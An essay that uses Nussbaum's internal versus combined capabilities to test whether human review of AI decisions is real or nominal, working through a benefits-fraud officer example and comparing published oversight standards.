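# Skill without the conditions to use it: Nussbaum's internal and combined capabilities as a test of human oversight of AI

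## Nussbaum's distinction and the problem of nominal oversight

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors the system and intervenes when its outputs or actions threaten harm. One common form is the human in the loop, who must review or approve each output before it takes effect. Suppose a health insurer uses an AI system to draft letters refusing payment for treatment, and a physician with long clinical experience must approve each letter before it goes out. The patient files run to about thirty pages. Her quota is 400 files in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 72 seconds for each file, or under two and a half seconds a page. She would recognise a wrong refusal if she read the file, but she doesn't have time. Every letter therefore carries a qualified doctor's approval, but wrong refusals go out about as often as they would without her review.

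The physician has the skill she needs but lacks the chance to use it. More training would not help her, and neither would a "reject" button, which she already has. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2011) offers two terms that fit this case in *The Central Capabilities*, the second chapter of her book *Creating Capabilities*. Internal capabilities are a person's trained or developed abilities. Combined capabilities are those abilities together with the social, political and economic conditions in which the person can actually choose to use them. The physician has the internal capability to catch a wrong refusal but lacks the combined one. Nussbaum used these terms to write about poverty, exclusion and what a just society owes its members.

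### Capability and functioning

The terms belong to the capabilities approach, which Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen developed to judge how well people's lives go by what each person is actually able to do and to be. The philosopher David Crocker (1995), in *Functioning and Capability*, explains why they chose this measure over income or how satisfied people feel. The same goods can leave one person well off and another badly off because people differ, and a person may be happy while functioning poorly.

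A functioning is an actual doing or being, such as voting, riding a bicycle or being well fed. It need not be strenuous; Nussbaum counts lying peacefully in the grass. A capability is the real opportunity for a functioning, whether or not the person takes it up. Ingrid Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, gives a homely example: her sister invites her on a trip and she stays at home because she would rather do something else. She had the capability to travel and chose not to have the functioning. (Sen's early writings use "capability" in the singular for the whole range of lives open to a person. Nussbaum and most later writers use the plural, with one capability for each thing the person could do or be.)

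Two people can therefore share a functioning and differ in capability. The standard illustration, for which Crocker cites Sen's *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (1985), involves two severely undernourished people. One, in Crocker's version a Somali refugee, is starving because she has no food. The other, an Irish hunger striker, is fasting with food within reach. A doctor who examined only their bodies might find no difference between them, but only the hunger striker could eat.

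Sen also considered including the choice in the description of the act. Fasting would then be a "refined functioning", defined as going without food when one could have eaten. *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* explains that this approach lets an observer keep studying what people achieve while still recording whether they had options. But the observer still has to find out whether the person had food available. Similarly, if two reviewers each approve all 400 of their files, their logs would be identical even if one read the files and agreed while the other only had time to approve them.

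For adults, Nussbaum holds, the proper aim of government is capability and not functioning. A state should see to it that people can be healthy or can take part in politics, and should then leave the choice to them. She makes an exception for children, whom the state may compel to attend school because adult capabilities depend on it. She also concedes that capabilities would be idle if nobody ever used them. (An overseer's freedom not to act is a less obvious good, since oversight is a job that someone does for the protection of others.)

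### Basic, internal and combined

Nussbaum distinguishes three levels of capability. Basic capabilities are the innate faculties that make later training possible, such as a newborn's capacity for language. She is wary of this category because a mother's nutrition affects how a child's faculties develop before birth, so even a newborn's faculties are not purely natural. She also foresees that someone might want to allocate political entitlements in proportion to innate talent. She rejects this, arguing that everyone should reach the same threshold and that those who need more help to reach it should get more. Basic capabilities matter little to questions about oversight because organisations recruit educated adults as overseers.

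Internal capabilities are what upbringing, schooling and practice make of those faculties. Nussbaum includes personality traits, intellectual and emotional capacities, bodily health, learning, and skills of perception and movement. Her running example is Vasanti, a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat, whose internal capabilities include her sewing skill, the political skill she has learned, a new self-confidence, and freedom from an earlier fear. The last two are easy to overlook. A reviewer who knows that an output is wrong but has never learned to trust her own judgement over a machine's lacks an internal capability, even if her technical knowledge is complete.

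Combined capabilities add the world outside. Nussbaum defines them as internal capabilities plus the "conditions in which functioning can actually be chosen", and Robeyns (2014), in *Unpacking functionings and capabilities, part 1*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, puts the definition on one line:

combined capabilities = internal capabilities + external circumstances

A person with great skill but no opportunity has no combined capability, because a combined capability requires both. Jens Peter Brune's notation in *Capabilitarianism without Paternalism?* (2018) shows this more clearly than a plus sign. Brune writes C for the ability inside the person and O for the opportunity outside, and treats capability in the full sense as the conjunction C ∧ O. The physician has skill without opportunity (C ∧ ¬O). The other two possibilities are opportunity without skill (¬C ∧ O) and neither (¬C ∧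 ¬O).

She is at least a near case of it, since she does have 72 seconds. Brune points out that both elements come in degrees. A skilled bricklayer in a Manila slum who has only plastic sheeting and corrugated metal cannot make proper use of what he knows, while someone with sturdy materials may know little about building. Brune concludes that each element needs its own threshold rather than one uniform standard for both. For oversight, this means an employer cannot make up for an unreadable workload by providing a better-qualified reviewer. The two elements are independent only up to a point, since an expert may need less time than a novice to see the same error, but even an expert cannot read thirty pages in 72 seconds.

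*Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* makes a related refinement. On the usual definition, a person who has a capability and chooses to use it will succeed, so she either has an option or doesn't. Robeyns finds this unhelpful for real life and adds robustness, the probability that a person would succeed if she tried. In her example, a man and a woman are equally talented and both free to pursue a profession, but bias against women lowers the woman's chances. It would be as misleading to deny that she has the opportunity as to treat it as equal to his. A reviewer who would catch one wrong refusal in five when trying her hardest similarly has some capability to catch errors, but a weak one.

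The same book illustrates external conditions with the example of going for a walk. A woman may have the skill and physical fitness but be unable to go because the law forbids her to leave the house without a male relative, or because there is a hurricane outside. The obstacle need not be intentional. Crocker, whose example is cycling, divides the conditions into access to resources (a bicycle), enabling conditions such as legal rights, and the absence of preventing conditions such as prohibitions or "threatening bayonets". His division applies fairly easily to overseers. Their resources are time and information. Their enabling conditions are the authority to reject an output and a control that actually stops it. The absence of preventing conditions means that they face no penalty for using either.

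### Two tasks for a society

Nussbaum draws the distinction because it corresponds to two "overlapping but distinct" tasks. One is to develop people's abilities, through means such as education, health care and support for families. The other is to protect people's opportunities to use those abilities. A society may do well at the first and badly at the second. Many societies, she writes, educate people to speak on political matters and then repress political speech. Many people are internally free to practise a religion that their government does not protect. Immigrants may have the skills to take part in politics but no legal right to do so. More schooling would not help any of these people, who already have the relevant abilities but lack the opportunity to use them.

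People can also have the conditions to use a skill without having the skill. Nussbaum imagines someone who is free to criticise the government openly but never developed the ability to think critically or speak in public. Nussbaum says some Indian states are like this on a larger scale, open to anyone who wants to take part but terrible at delivering the health care and education that would enable people to do so.

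The silenced speaker still has her internal capability, but the citizen who never learned to criticise has neither kind, because a combined capability includes the internal one by definition. Nussbaum accepts this consequence and adds that a society that provides the conditions but not the skill has still "done at least some things right". An insurer that gave an untrained clerk a whole morning for each file and undisputed authority to reject the machine's draft would deserve the same limited credit for supplying the conditions for oversight, even though the clerk could not yet carry it out.

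Nussbaum's remarks on Vasanti's Gujarat add a complication. Because political participation there is high, she credits the state with extending political capabilities to all. She also says it has done less well on related internal capabilities, such as education, adequate information and confidence, for women, the poor and religious minorities. These claims seem to conflict, since nobody can have a combined capability without the internal one, so they must concern different capabilities. Voting requires less than forming an independent view of what the government is doing, and a person may be able to do only the first. Any claim that someone is capable therefore has to specify what she is capable of. The physician, for example, is fully capable of pressing "reject" but has difficulty knowing when to press it.

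That passage also lists "adequate information" among the internal capabilities. A file on a person's desk is part of her circumstances, but what she learns by reading it becomes part of her. Nussbaum warns that the distinction "is not sharp", because people usually acquire an internal capability through some kind of functioning and may lose it if they have no opportunity to function. She keeps the distinction as a useful heuristic for diagnosing what a society has achieved and where it falls short. One of Robeyns's readers asked whether a child's confident personality is internal or the product of a loving home. Robeyns replied that a simple analysis could miss such histories and a better one could include them, and that applying the approach is a matter of craftsmanship, with no algorithm to follow. It seems right to expect the same when applying the distinction to oversight, where it can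 direct attention to the overseer or to her circumstances but will not produce a score.

Nussbaum infers that people in Gujarat have the capability to vote because they do vote. She remarks that it seems hard to do otherwise empirically, even though a person might be fully capable of voting and choose not to. Brune goes further, saying that nobody can tell what kind of capability a person has, or how far it has developed, without looking at the relevant functionings. A record of no votes, like a record of no rejected letters, is much harder to interpret than a record of voting, which is good evidence of the capability to vote.

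### The dispute over terms

In 1990 Nussbaum called combined capabilities "external capabilities", and defined them as internal capabilities plus the external material and social conditions that make the functioning available. Crocker thought the label was misleading because what it names is partly internal. He found it clearer to say that a functioning realises an internal capability and requires an external opportunity. Robeyns, who thinks the change of term was right, reports that Nussbaum credits Crocker in *Women and Human Development* (2000) with persuading her to make it.

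Robeyns accepts the distinction but objects to some of Nussbaum's terms. Most people who use the approach take "capability" to mean a real opportunity, whereas an internal capability is only an element of a capability or a precondition for one. She would prefer to speak of skills, talents, character traits and abilities, and to use "capability" for what Nussbaum calls a combined capability. She also objects to "basic" because the word already had other uses. Sen uses it for the capabilities a person needs to escape poverty, and some political philosophers use it for the most urgent moral entitlements. In the blog post she suggested replacing "basic capabilities" with "inborn capabilities", and in the later book she proposed "innate human characteristics". Brune reads Nussbaum's term as referring to a predisposition to a capability, or a potential for a potential.

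Some of this is minor, but Nussbaum and Sen do differ in substance. On Crocker's reading, Sen restricts capabilities to the options facing a person, while Nussbaum also counts the powers within her. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of someone living in polluted Los Angeles. He wanted to say that she cannot breathe clean air here and now but keeps a general capability to do so, since she could move away. In Crocker's reconstruction, Sen replied that we have to look at the whole set of things she could do in combination. If she could afford to leave, she has the capability. If leaving is impossible, or possible only at extreme risk or cost, she has little or none. Similarly, the physician could slow down and read every page, but whether that is a real option depends on what would happen to her if she did.

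Crocker agrees with Nussbaum that personal powers need a separate account. Without one, he argues, it is easy to forget that institutions have to cultivate people's abilities if those people are to take advantage of the options open to them. That is a good reason to keep both halves of the distinction. But Robeyns's complaint about vocabulary has some force when applied to oversight. An employer who says that its reviewers are "capable" of catching errors may mean only that they hold the right qualifications, and in ordinary English the sentence would be true. Nussbaum's adjectives, "internal" and "combined", prevent this confusion as long as people keep using them.

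### Operators and regulators

An operator is the person an organisation assigns to oversee an AI system in use, such as a caseworker who checks a system's recommendations on welfare claims or a nurse who responds to a system's alerts. Legal texts sometimes also use the word for the companies that supply or deploy a system. Some operators are humans in the loop, who approve each output in advance, as the physician does. Others watch a system that acts by itself and step in when something looks wrong. In both arrangements the decisive act is the override, in which the operator rejects, changes or stops what the system has produced or is doing. Oversight is nominal when it exists on paper but the operator cannot in practice find errors or change outcomes.

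A regulator is a public body that supervises those who develop or use AI systems, and the word also covers its staff. Regulators seldom see individual outputs. Their job is to establish whether a developer's or user's practices are acceptable and to make it change them if they are not. They too can have skill without the conditions for using it. An agency may employ engineers who could find the flaw in a company's safety tests but have no power to obtain the results. Conversely, it may have wide powers to demand documents but no staff who can understand them.

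## The test stated as an argument

Suppose a state agency pays unemployment benefits and uses an AI system to look for fraud. The system compares the earnings claimants report with the wages employers report and flags claims where the two disagree. A benefits officer must confirm or clear each flag. When she confirms one, the agency stops the payments and demands back what it has already paid.

One of the flags she reviews concerns a warehouse worker who earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter and then lost his job. He claimed benefit for the remaining nine weeks and truthfully reported no earnings. His employer filed only a total for the quarter. The system spread the $5,200 evenly over thirteen weeks, at $400 a week, and flagged $3,600 of undeclared pay for the nine weeks he had claimed. The officer has done this job for eleven years and knows that a quarterly total cannot show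 which weeks someone worked. She needs more than that knowledge for her review to protect him.

### The four steps

Nussbaum's distinction yields the following argument.

1. Oversight offered as protection against an AI system's errors is real only if an assigned person can find a harmful output and change what happens as a result of it.
2. Being able to do this in a given job is a combined capability. It takes a trained ability together with external conditions in which the person can use it.
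3. An organisation can supply the ability, by hiring or training, and withhold the conditions.
4. So the presence of a qualified person does not show that oversight is real, and where the conditions are missing it is empty.

The argument is valid. In Brune's notation, real oversight requires C ∧ O, both ability and opportunity. Since someone can have the ability without the opportunity (C ∧ ¬O), C alone does not establish that oversight is real. Lack of opportunity (¬O) is enough to rule it out. Having both is still not sufficient for real oversight, because C ∧ O leaves open whether anyone actually protects the warehouse worker.

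Step 3 is only the claim that a gap between skill and conditions can occur. Other writers describe this gap without using Nussbaum's terms. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use "fictional human oversight" for cases where the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. They want organisations to replace claims that a human is in the loop with "explicit tests of reviewing power", covering expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists similar conditions (usable evidence, time to assess it, authority and a means of changing the outcome) and calls approval without them largely formal. Neither work estimates how common the problem is, so they support only the claim that it can occur.

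Kasneci and Kasneci list expertise, time and authority among several requirements. Nussbaum's distinction separates expertise, which the officer has herself, from time and authority, which her employer controls. An agency that finds its reviewers missing errors needs to know whether they lack expertise, or the time and authority to use it, before it spends money on a remedy.

### Existing work on capabilities and AI

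Most work applying the capabilities approach to AI is about the people AI systems affect. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, build on Nussbaum's combined capabilities and on "conversion factors", the approach's term for whatever determines how far a person can use a resource to do or be something. A bicycle greatly extends what someone can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but does little for someone in a desert. Ratti and Graves want developers to ask which conversion factors they assume their end users have. Their main case is a health-risk algorithm that treated past medical spending as a sign of medical need. Spending tracks need only among people who can get care, and the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients.

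They turn the question into an internal audit. Developers document how they built the system, and software then searches the documents for places where data or assumptions bear on conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists interpret the results and discuss design changes with the developers. At the benefits agency, such an audit would check whether the warehouse worker can get payslips from a former employer, or whether he still lives at the address on file, but it would not cover the officer. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) also uses combined capabilities and likewise focuses on how AI systems shape people's choices by structuring the settings in which they act.

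Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, treat oversight as a human capacity that education should develop, from school through professional training to lifelong learning. They object that current rules assume this capacity without providing any way to build it. The objection is fair, but it concerns only internal capability. Another course would not show the officer which weeks the man worked at the warehouse. Nobody appears to have applied Nussbaum's distinction to the people who oversee AI systems, so the four-step argument is built from her terms and does not rest on an established theory.

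Ratti and Graves's question still applies, however. An agency that relies on human review also makes assumptions about the reviewer, and someone can check whether they are true.

### Applying the test

Whoever applies the test (an auditor, a court, the agency itself) must first name the act of oversight, who performs it and when. This is necessary because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) explains, a human in the loop may approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch a stream of activity or investigate an incident, each with different information and a different workload. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in its details, while someone who sees every small action may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

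For the benefits officer, the act might be clearing a wrong flag before payments stop, or noticing that the system keeps flagging people who worked for only part of a quarter. She might be able to do the first but not the second, because she receives files one at a time and may never see the pattern. If she can only recommend clearing a flag and her supervisor decides, the assessor has to examine both people's parts in the act. Oversight may fail at the supervisor's step if the supervisor receives two hundred recommendations a day.

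What happens when the officer does nothing also matters. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) draws on a taxonomy by Baum and Laux, who distinguish a person whose input the process needs to produce any output from a person outside the process who can correct it. On their account, only the second provides oversight, and an approval step that people complete routinely provides none. The officer's role is formally an approval step, since a flag takes effect only if she confirms it. The worker keeps his money for now if she leaves the flag alone, but she has to clear her queue by the end of the day, and confirming is quicker than investigating. If the agency changed its rules so that flags took effect unless she objected within 24 hours, claimants would lose their income when she did nothing, even though her skill would be the same.

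The assessor can then isolate the skill by asking whether the officer would recognise the error if she had the complete file, no deadline and nobody watching her. This officer would, but a new colleague might take the $400 a week at face value, and no amount of extra time with the same screen would change that.

The assessor then examines the external conditions one at a time. The officer's screen shows a fraud score and the quarterly total, but she must telephone the employer for the weekly figures. A proper check takes about twenty minutes, but she receives 120 flags in a seven-hour day, which allows three and a half minutes for each. She has the authority to clear a flag on her own signature. If an employer rings back after she has confirmed a flag, she can withdraw the confirmation until four o'clock, when the system sends the day's orders to the payments office. Her manager circulates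 a monthly table of how many flags each officer has cleared and asks those who cleared the most to explain themselves.

The assessor shouldn't count a condition as met merely because the agency has supplied something. If the agency answered complaints by attaching the employer's raw payroll file, with its codes unexplained, an experienced officer might find the weekly figures in a minute and a newcomer might never find them. The assessor therefore has to consider conversion factors, which affect what this particular officer can do with the file. The condition also has to be dependable. Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit, whose work Nussbaum endorses, call this capability security. Her example is Vasanti, who had real opportunities while she was living on a loan from her brothers but could not rely on those opportunities, because her brothers could call in the loan at any time. An officer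 who can clear flags freely only while a sympathetic manager is in post is in a similar position.

A condition can also hold for each case separately but not for all of them together. The officer could give any one flag its twenty minutes, but she has time to do this for only twenty-one of her 120 flags. *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* reports the economist Kaushik Basu's related argument that whether an option is truly open to someone depends on the choices others make. In the book's example, a family can pay for only one child's higher education, so a teenager can go only if no older sibling has already gone. Similarly, if a dozen officers share one specialist who can take ten difficult cases a day, any one officer may refer a case, but all twelve cannot do so on the same day. The assessor therefore has to look at the whole caseload, not at a sample file on a quiet morning.

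Four results are possible, each with its own remedy.

| Skill | External conditions | The officer's position | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | She can find the wrong flag and stop its effects | Maintain both, and check that she uses them |
| Present | Missing | She knows what to look for but cannot look, or cannot act on what she finds | Change the job: fewer flags, weekly pay on the screen, a later cut-off, no ranking by flags cleared |
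| Missing | Present | She has the time and the power, but the quarterly total looks to her like proof | Train her, or assign someone who already knows |
| Missing | Missing | Her signature adds nothing | Supply both, or stop presenting the review as protection and protect claimants some other way |

A government can easily choose a remedy without making this diagnosis. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud. MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that they often did not monitor, charged them with fraud and, if they did not reply, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. All this could happen without human involvement. An audit later found that 93 per cent of these determinations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a human reviewer had taken part. After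 a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

The comparison suggests that reviewers helped, although the cases they saw may have differed from the rest. Even so, nearly half of the accusations that people approved were false. We cannot tell from the two percentages whether the reviewers failed to recognise the errors or recognised them and could not pursue them. The state needed to train them if they lacked skill, but if they lacked time or records, having a person review every case would give the same reviewers more cases, unless the state also hired more of them or changed which records they could see.

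### Other reasons to put a person in the loop

Step 1 covers oversight that an organisation offers as protection against errors. Organisations also put people in the loop for other purposes, and Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles. A person may correct errors, act as a backstop when the system breaks down, give reasons for a decision, respect the dignity of the person it concerns, take responsibility, or slow the process down. She may also be there merely to show that the organisation has done something, to preserve a human job, or to help users deal with the machine.

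These roles need different powers. As Crootof and colleagues point out, someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies decisions needs insight into how the system reached them but doesn't need the power to change them. If the organisation only wants someone to absorb liability, it may be enough for her to be present without any power.

So an officer who could not clear any flags might still do useful work. She could meet the warehouse worker, explain which figures led to the flag and tell him which payslips to bring to an appeal. The four-step argument counts against this work only if the agency also tells the public that her review prevents false accusations.

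However, the argument applies to more of the nine roles than one might expect, including responsibility. Crootof and colleagues accept that the person in the loop might legitimately be held responsible if she has "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. Judgement is an internal capability and the other three are external conditions, so fair responsibility requires much the same combined capability as error correction. Without it, the officer is what M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame and so shields the system and the people who designed, bought and deployed it.

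Dignity is less clear-cut. Some people hold that a human presence in itself makes a decision more humane, so the officer's powers do not matter. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version easier to accept, in which her presence matters because of what she does, such as considering individual circumstances or hearing a challenge. On that version, an officer who listens to the warehouse worker's account but can't act on it shows him little respect. Naming a different act adapts the test to any such role, and each act has its own conditions. To explain a flag, for example, she needs to know how the system calculated it, but she doesn't need a button that clears it.

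The qualification in step 1 creates a loophole. An agency whose reviewers prove unable to correct anything could reply that they were only there to provide a human touch. Crootof and colleagues propose that lawmakers who require a human either state the intended role themselves or make those who design or deploy the system state it. They suggest rewarding a well-defended account with lighter regulation and fining those who refuse to give one. They also warn that professionals who want to protect their jobs often present that aim as error correction. A statement made in advance would establish which act the assessor has to examine, and it would be hard to withdraw after the false accusations came to light.

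### Freedom and duty

Step 2 uses a concept that Nussbaum designed for a different relationship. In her theory, a society owes capabilities to each person for that person's own sake, and it has done its part even if she doesn't use them. But if the agency gives the officer all the time and power she needs and she confirms the flags without reading them, the warehouse worker is no better off. The officer also isn't owed the power to clear fraud flags in the way that a state owes her a vote. She has a duty to protect other people, and it seems wrong to describe that duty as a freedom she may decline to use.

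The distinction between internal and combined capabilities can be separated from the theory of justice in which it appears. *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* insists that functionings and capabilities are value-neutral categories. Describing people by what they are able to do and deciding which of those abilities deserve support are separate decisions, and each needs its own justification. The book quotes Frances Stewart and Séverine Deneulin, who count committing murder as a capability with negative value and riding a one-wheeled bicycle as a trivial one. If "capability" covers those, it can also cover clearing a fraud flag. The claim that being able to do something takes both an ability and suitable conditions does not depend on Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities, or on her view that every citizen is entitled to them. The reason to give the officer the power to clear flags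 is the warehouse worker's interests, not the officer's.

Some of Nussbaum's judgements do not apply to human oversight of AI. She thinks conditions that stunt a person's inner development do deeper harm than conditions that stop someone from using a developed ability, which she compares to imprisonment. This difference does not matter to the warehouse worker, who receives the same demand for $3,600 whether the officer failed to recognise the error or had no time to look for it.

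Her preference for leaving the choice to the individual does not carry over either. She herself makes an exception for respectful treatment, which she argues a government must give its citizens rather than offer as an option they may buy or forgo. How an agency treats a claimant seems closer to this case than to the choice of whether to vote, so the agency may require its officer to check flags, not just enable her to.

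The objection does limit what the test can establish. Combined capability is necessary for oversight that protects people from error, but it isn't sufficient. An officer with the skill and every external condition may still be idle, or may believe that most claimants cheat and see no reason to telephone an employer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes willingness in its definition of "oversight capability", a choice that belongs with the comparison of rival standards. Willingness is kept separate here because an unwilling officer needs supervision or discipline rather than a training course or a shorter queue. The line can be hard to draw. An officer who doesn't contradict the machine may lack the confidence to do so, which is a missing internal capability, or may have the ability and not bother to use it.

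The duty also gives a reason to apply the test first, because a person can hardly have a duty to do what she cannot do. The agency could fairly reprimand the officer for ignoring 21 flags that she had time to check, but not for failing to check 120.

### How much is enough

The conditions for oversight are seldom wholly missing. In three and a half minutes the officer will catch some errors, perhaps a wrong employer name or impossible dates. Step 4's claim that oversight is empty where the conditions are missing is therefore too strong if "empty" means that she achieves nothing.

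Robeyns's robustness, the probability of succeeding if one tries, helps here. For a wrong flag, it has two parts:

P(corrected) = P(found) × P(changed | found)

The first factor depends mainly on skill, information and time. The second depends on authority, a working means of intervention and protection from penalty. Suppose 40 of the day's 120 flags are wrong. The officer finds half of them, but in half of those cases the employer's answer reaches her after four o'clock, when she has already confirmed the flag and can no longer withdraw it. She has then corrected ten, and thirty people receive a demand for money they do not owe. If she found all forty and the cut-off still defeated her half the time, twenty would get through. Each factor sets a ceiling on what improving the other can achieve, which is why an agency can spend heavily on one and be disappointed. (Finding out what the two probabilities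 are in a real office is a separate and difficult problem.)

Whether catching ten errors out of forty is enough depends on what happens in the other thirty cases. If a confirmed flag leads only to a letter asking for payslips, her review may be useful because claimants still have another chance to correct the error. If it stops their rent money the same day, a review that misses three errors in four does not adequately protect them. The threshold should therefore be higher when the harm is more severe or harder to undo, and it can be lower when another effective check follows. Oversight that falls below the threshold is nominal, even if it catches some errors.

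Nussbaum faces a similar problem in setting thresholds for her central capabilities. If a threshold is too high, no nation can meet it, and if it is too low, nations can meet it while giving people less than dignity requires. She wants it to be aspirational but not utopian, and leaves the exact level to each nation's legislators, courts and democratic politics. If the standard for reviewers required them to catch every wrong flag, even careful human review would count as nominal. Her answer also suggests that the benefits agency should not set the threshold alone. The agency saves money when its officers work quickly and recovers money when they confirm flags, so it has an interest in a low threshold. A legislature or an outside regulator would be a better choice, and it should set the level before anyone knows how the officers perform.

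The agency could meet a demanding threshold without hiring six times as many officers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends layers of oversight that depend on the stakes, with individual human approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people. The agency could send the officer only the twenty-one flags that threatened a household's entire income, with the weekly pay records and the twenty minutes that each one needs. The other ninety-nine claimants would get a letter asking for payslips, and their payments would continue until they had had a chance to answer. The agency could then truthfully say that an officer had checked those twenty-one flags, but it could not say so of the rest.

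## How the test compares with other standards for oversight

Researchers in several fields have proposed standards for when human oversight works, and the EU and UK have written their own into law. Nearly all of these standards mention knowledge, authority and some means of intervening, as the four-step argument does. But they group these elements differently, and some require qualities that Nussbaum's distinction doesn't cover. The benefits officer, who has 120 flags a day and a screen that shows pay only by the quarter, is a convenient case for comparing them.

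### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues set out the most detailed scholarly standard in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

An overseer needs causal power, defined as the power to establish "a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world". How much she needs depends on the job. A person working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation and report the problem to the supplier. Watching is not enough, and neither are "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an intervention that everyone in the workplace ignores.

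She also needs epistemic access, meaning that she knows what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what each intervention would lead to. Her knowledge may have gaps as long as she knows enough to reduce the risk.

Self-control, in their sense, means an overseer can decide on any course of action open to her and then carry it out. Someone who is drunk, badly short of sleep or having a seizure lacks it. So does someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles when the work is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. A worker who hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot would have injured a colleague, counts as having made a real decision.

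Finally, she needs fitting intentions, which means she must want to reduce risks while giving suitable weight to the interests of users and others. An overseer may fall short because she lacks motivation or has a conflict of interest. At worst, a racist overseeing the admissions tool could use a working override to mark down applicants of colour whom the tool had ranked highly.

On a common philosophical view, which Sterz and colleagues adopt, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the matter in question. They can therefore shorten their definition to a formula:

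effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

The formula is consistent with the earlier conclusion that the agency could not fairly reprimand the officer for failing to check all 120 flags. She lacks epistemic access to the flags she has no time to check, so she is not responsible for errors in them. Under the formula, two people, such as the officer and the manager who set her quota, can also share responsibility for one risk.

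Sterz and colleagues do not list competence as a separate condition, although many readers would expect them to. They reason that a competent person is, roughly, someone who knows what to do and is actually able to do it, and that the four conditions already cover both. They add that an incompetent overseer is unlikely to be effective. This reasoning is sound if "able" includes having the means to act, but employers often call people "competent" or "capable" on the basis of qualifications alone.

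The four conditions do not by themselves show what causes a failure. The experienced officer doesn't know which weeks the warehouse worker worked, because she would have to phone for the figures and has no time. Her new colleague doesn't know either, because he accepts the system's figure of $400 a week and sees no reason to call anyone. Both lack epistemic access, but in Nussbaum's terms only she has the internal capability, so a shorter queue would help her and not him.

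Sterz and colleagues go some way towards filling this gap with a table of sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight. They sort the factors by where they arise:

| Where the factor arises | Usually helps | Usually hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | Ways to intervene; a pace and display the overseer can adapt; understandable workings; readable inputs and outputs; preselection of outputs to review | |
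| The overseer | Training; expertise in the subject; conscientiousness; motivation | Exhaustion; automation bias |
| Her working environment | Good job design; arrangements for independent thinking; accountability (which can also hinder) | Conflicting roles; time pressure |

Sterz and colleagues also mark which of the four conditions each factor affects. Fourteen of the sixteen factors affect epistemic access, and only training affects all four conditions. They based these links on reasoning rather than measurement, and they say that some depend on context and need empirical research. Even so, a careful user of the table could identify the officer's problem without having read Nussbaum, because the table groups factors about the overseer separately from factors about her surroundings.

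The sorting also resembles Robeyns's division of conversion factors into personal (such as being able to read), social (such as rules and norms) and environmental (such as climate and roads). Conversion factors also show that how useful a resource is depends on the person using it. For example, an experienced officer could use the raw payroll file, but a newcomer might not be able to.

Penalties are harder to classify. Sterz and colleagues count an unattractive option as a real one, and they suggest that having to file a report after every override may lead an overseer to form the wrong intentions. On that approach, the monthly table that singles out officers who clear many flags would count mainly as a threat to the officer's motivation. Sen's reply to Williams suggests instead that an option available only at extreme sacrifice is hardly an option. Sterz and colleagues do treat accountability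 as part of the working environment, so they wouldn't simply blame the officer. But treating protection from penalty as a separate external condition makes it clearer that the manager who circulates the table has to change something.

### Where the line falls between person and circumstances

*Keeping an Eye on AI* builds on the four conditions and names two preconditions for a successful intervention. "Oversight capability" concerns whether the overseer is able to act, and includes her authority, skills, willingness, awareness of the situation and coordination with other overseers. "Intervention feasibility" concerns whether a given intervention is available and workable in the circumstances. That depends on how often she would have to intervene, the time and effort required, the financial cost, the damage to reputation, the urgency, the risk of getting it wrong, and the policies in force.

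Authority therefore falls on the same side of this line as skill, although Nussbaum would treat it as an external condition because the agency grants it and can take it away. Awareness of the situation is also partly external, since it depends partly on what the screen shows. Effort, which the paper counts under feasibility, varies with skill, since an experienced officer may spot an impossible date in seconds. The line seems to separate what an overseer brings to every case from what a particular intervention would demand of her.

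That division makes sense for someone planning a control room, who has to decide whom to put on a shift and which interventions the shift can manage. It is less useful to an auditor, because a finding that the officer has low oversight capability might mean either that she needs a month's training or that a director needs to sign a form. Neither of the paper's terms corresponds to a combined capability, which would require parts of both.

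The paper's account of monitoring is closer to Nussbaum's distinction. It requires that relevant information be available and that the overseer detect it and interpret it correctly. Whether the weekly pay figures are on the screen depends on the officer's circumstances, while knowing that a quarterly total cannot show which weeks someone worked is part of her skill. Detection depends on both, since she can miss a figure because the screen is badly designed or because she is inattentive.

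*Keeping an Eye on AI* is also better suited to cases with several overseers. It separates real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers watch for patterns and retrain or redesign the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. With this division, the benefits officer who can't see that the system keeps flagging people who worked for part of a quarter could pass a few suspicious cases to someone who can look at all of them. The paper also offers a template for documenting such arrangements and tries it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who did what showed that responsibility might be diffused between two designated overseers. Each might have the skill, time and authority to find an error, and so pass Nussbaum's test, but leave the checking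 to the other.

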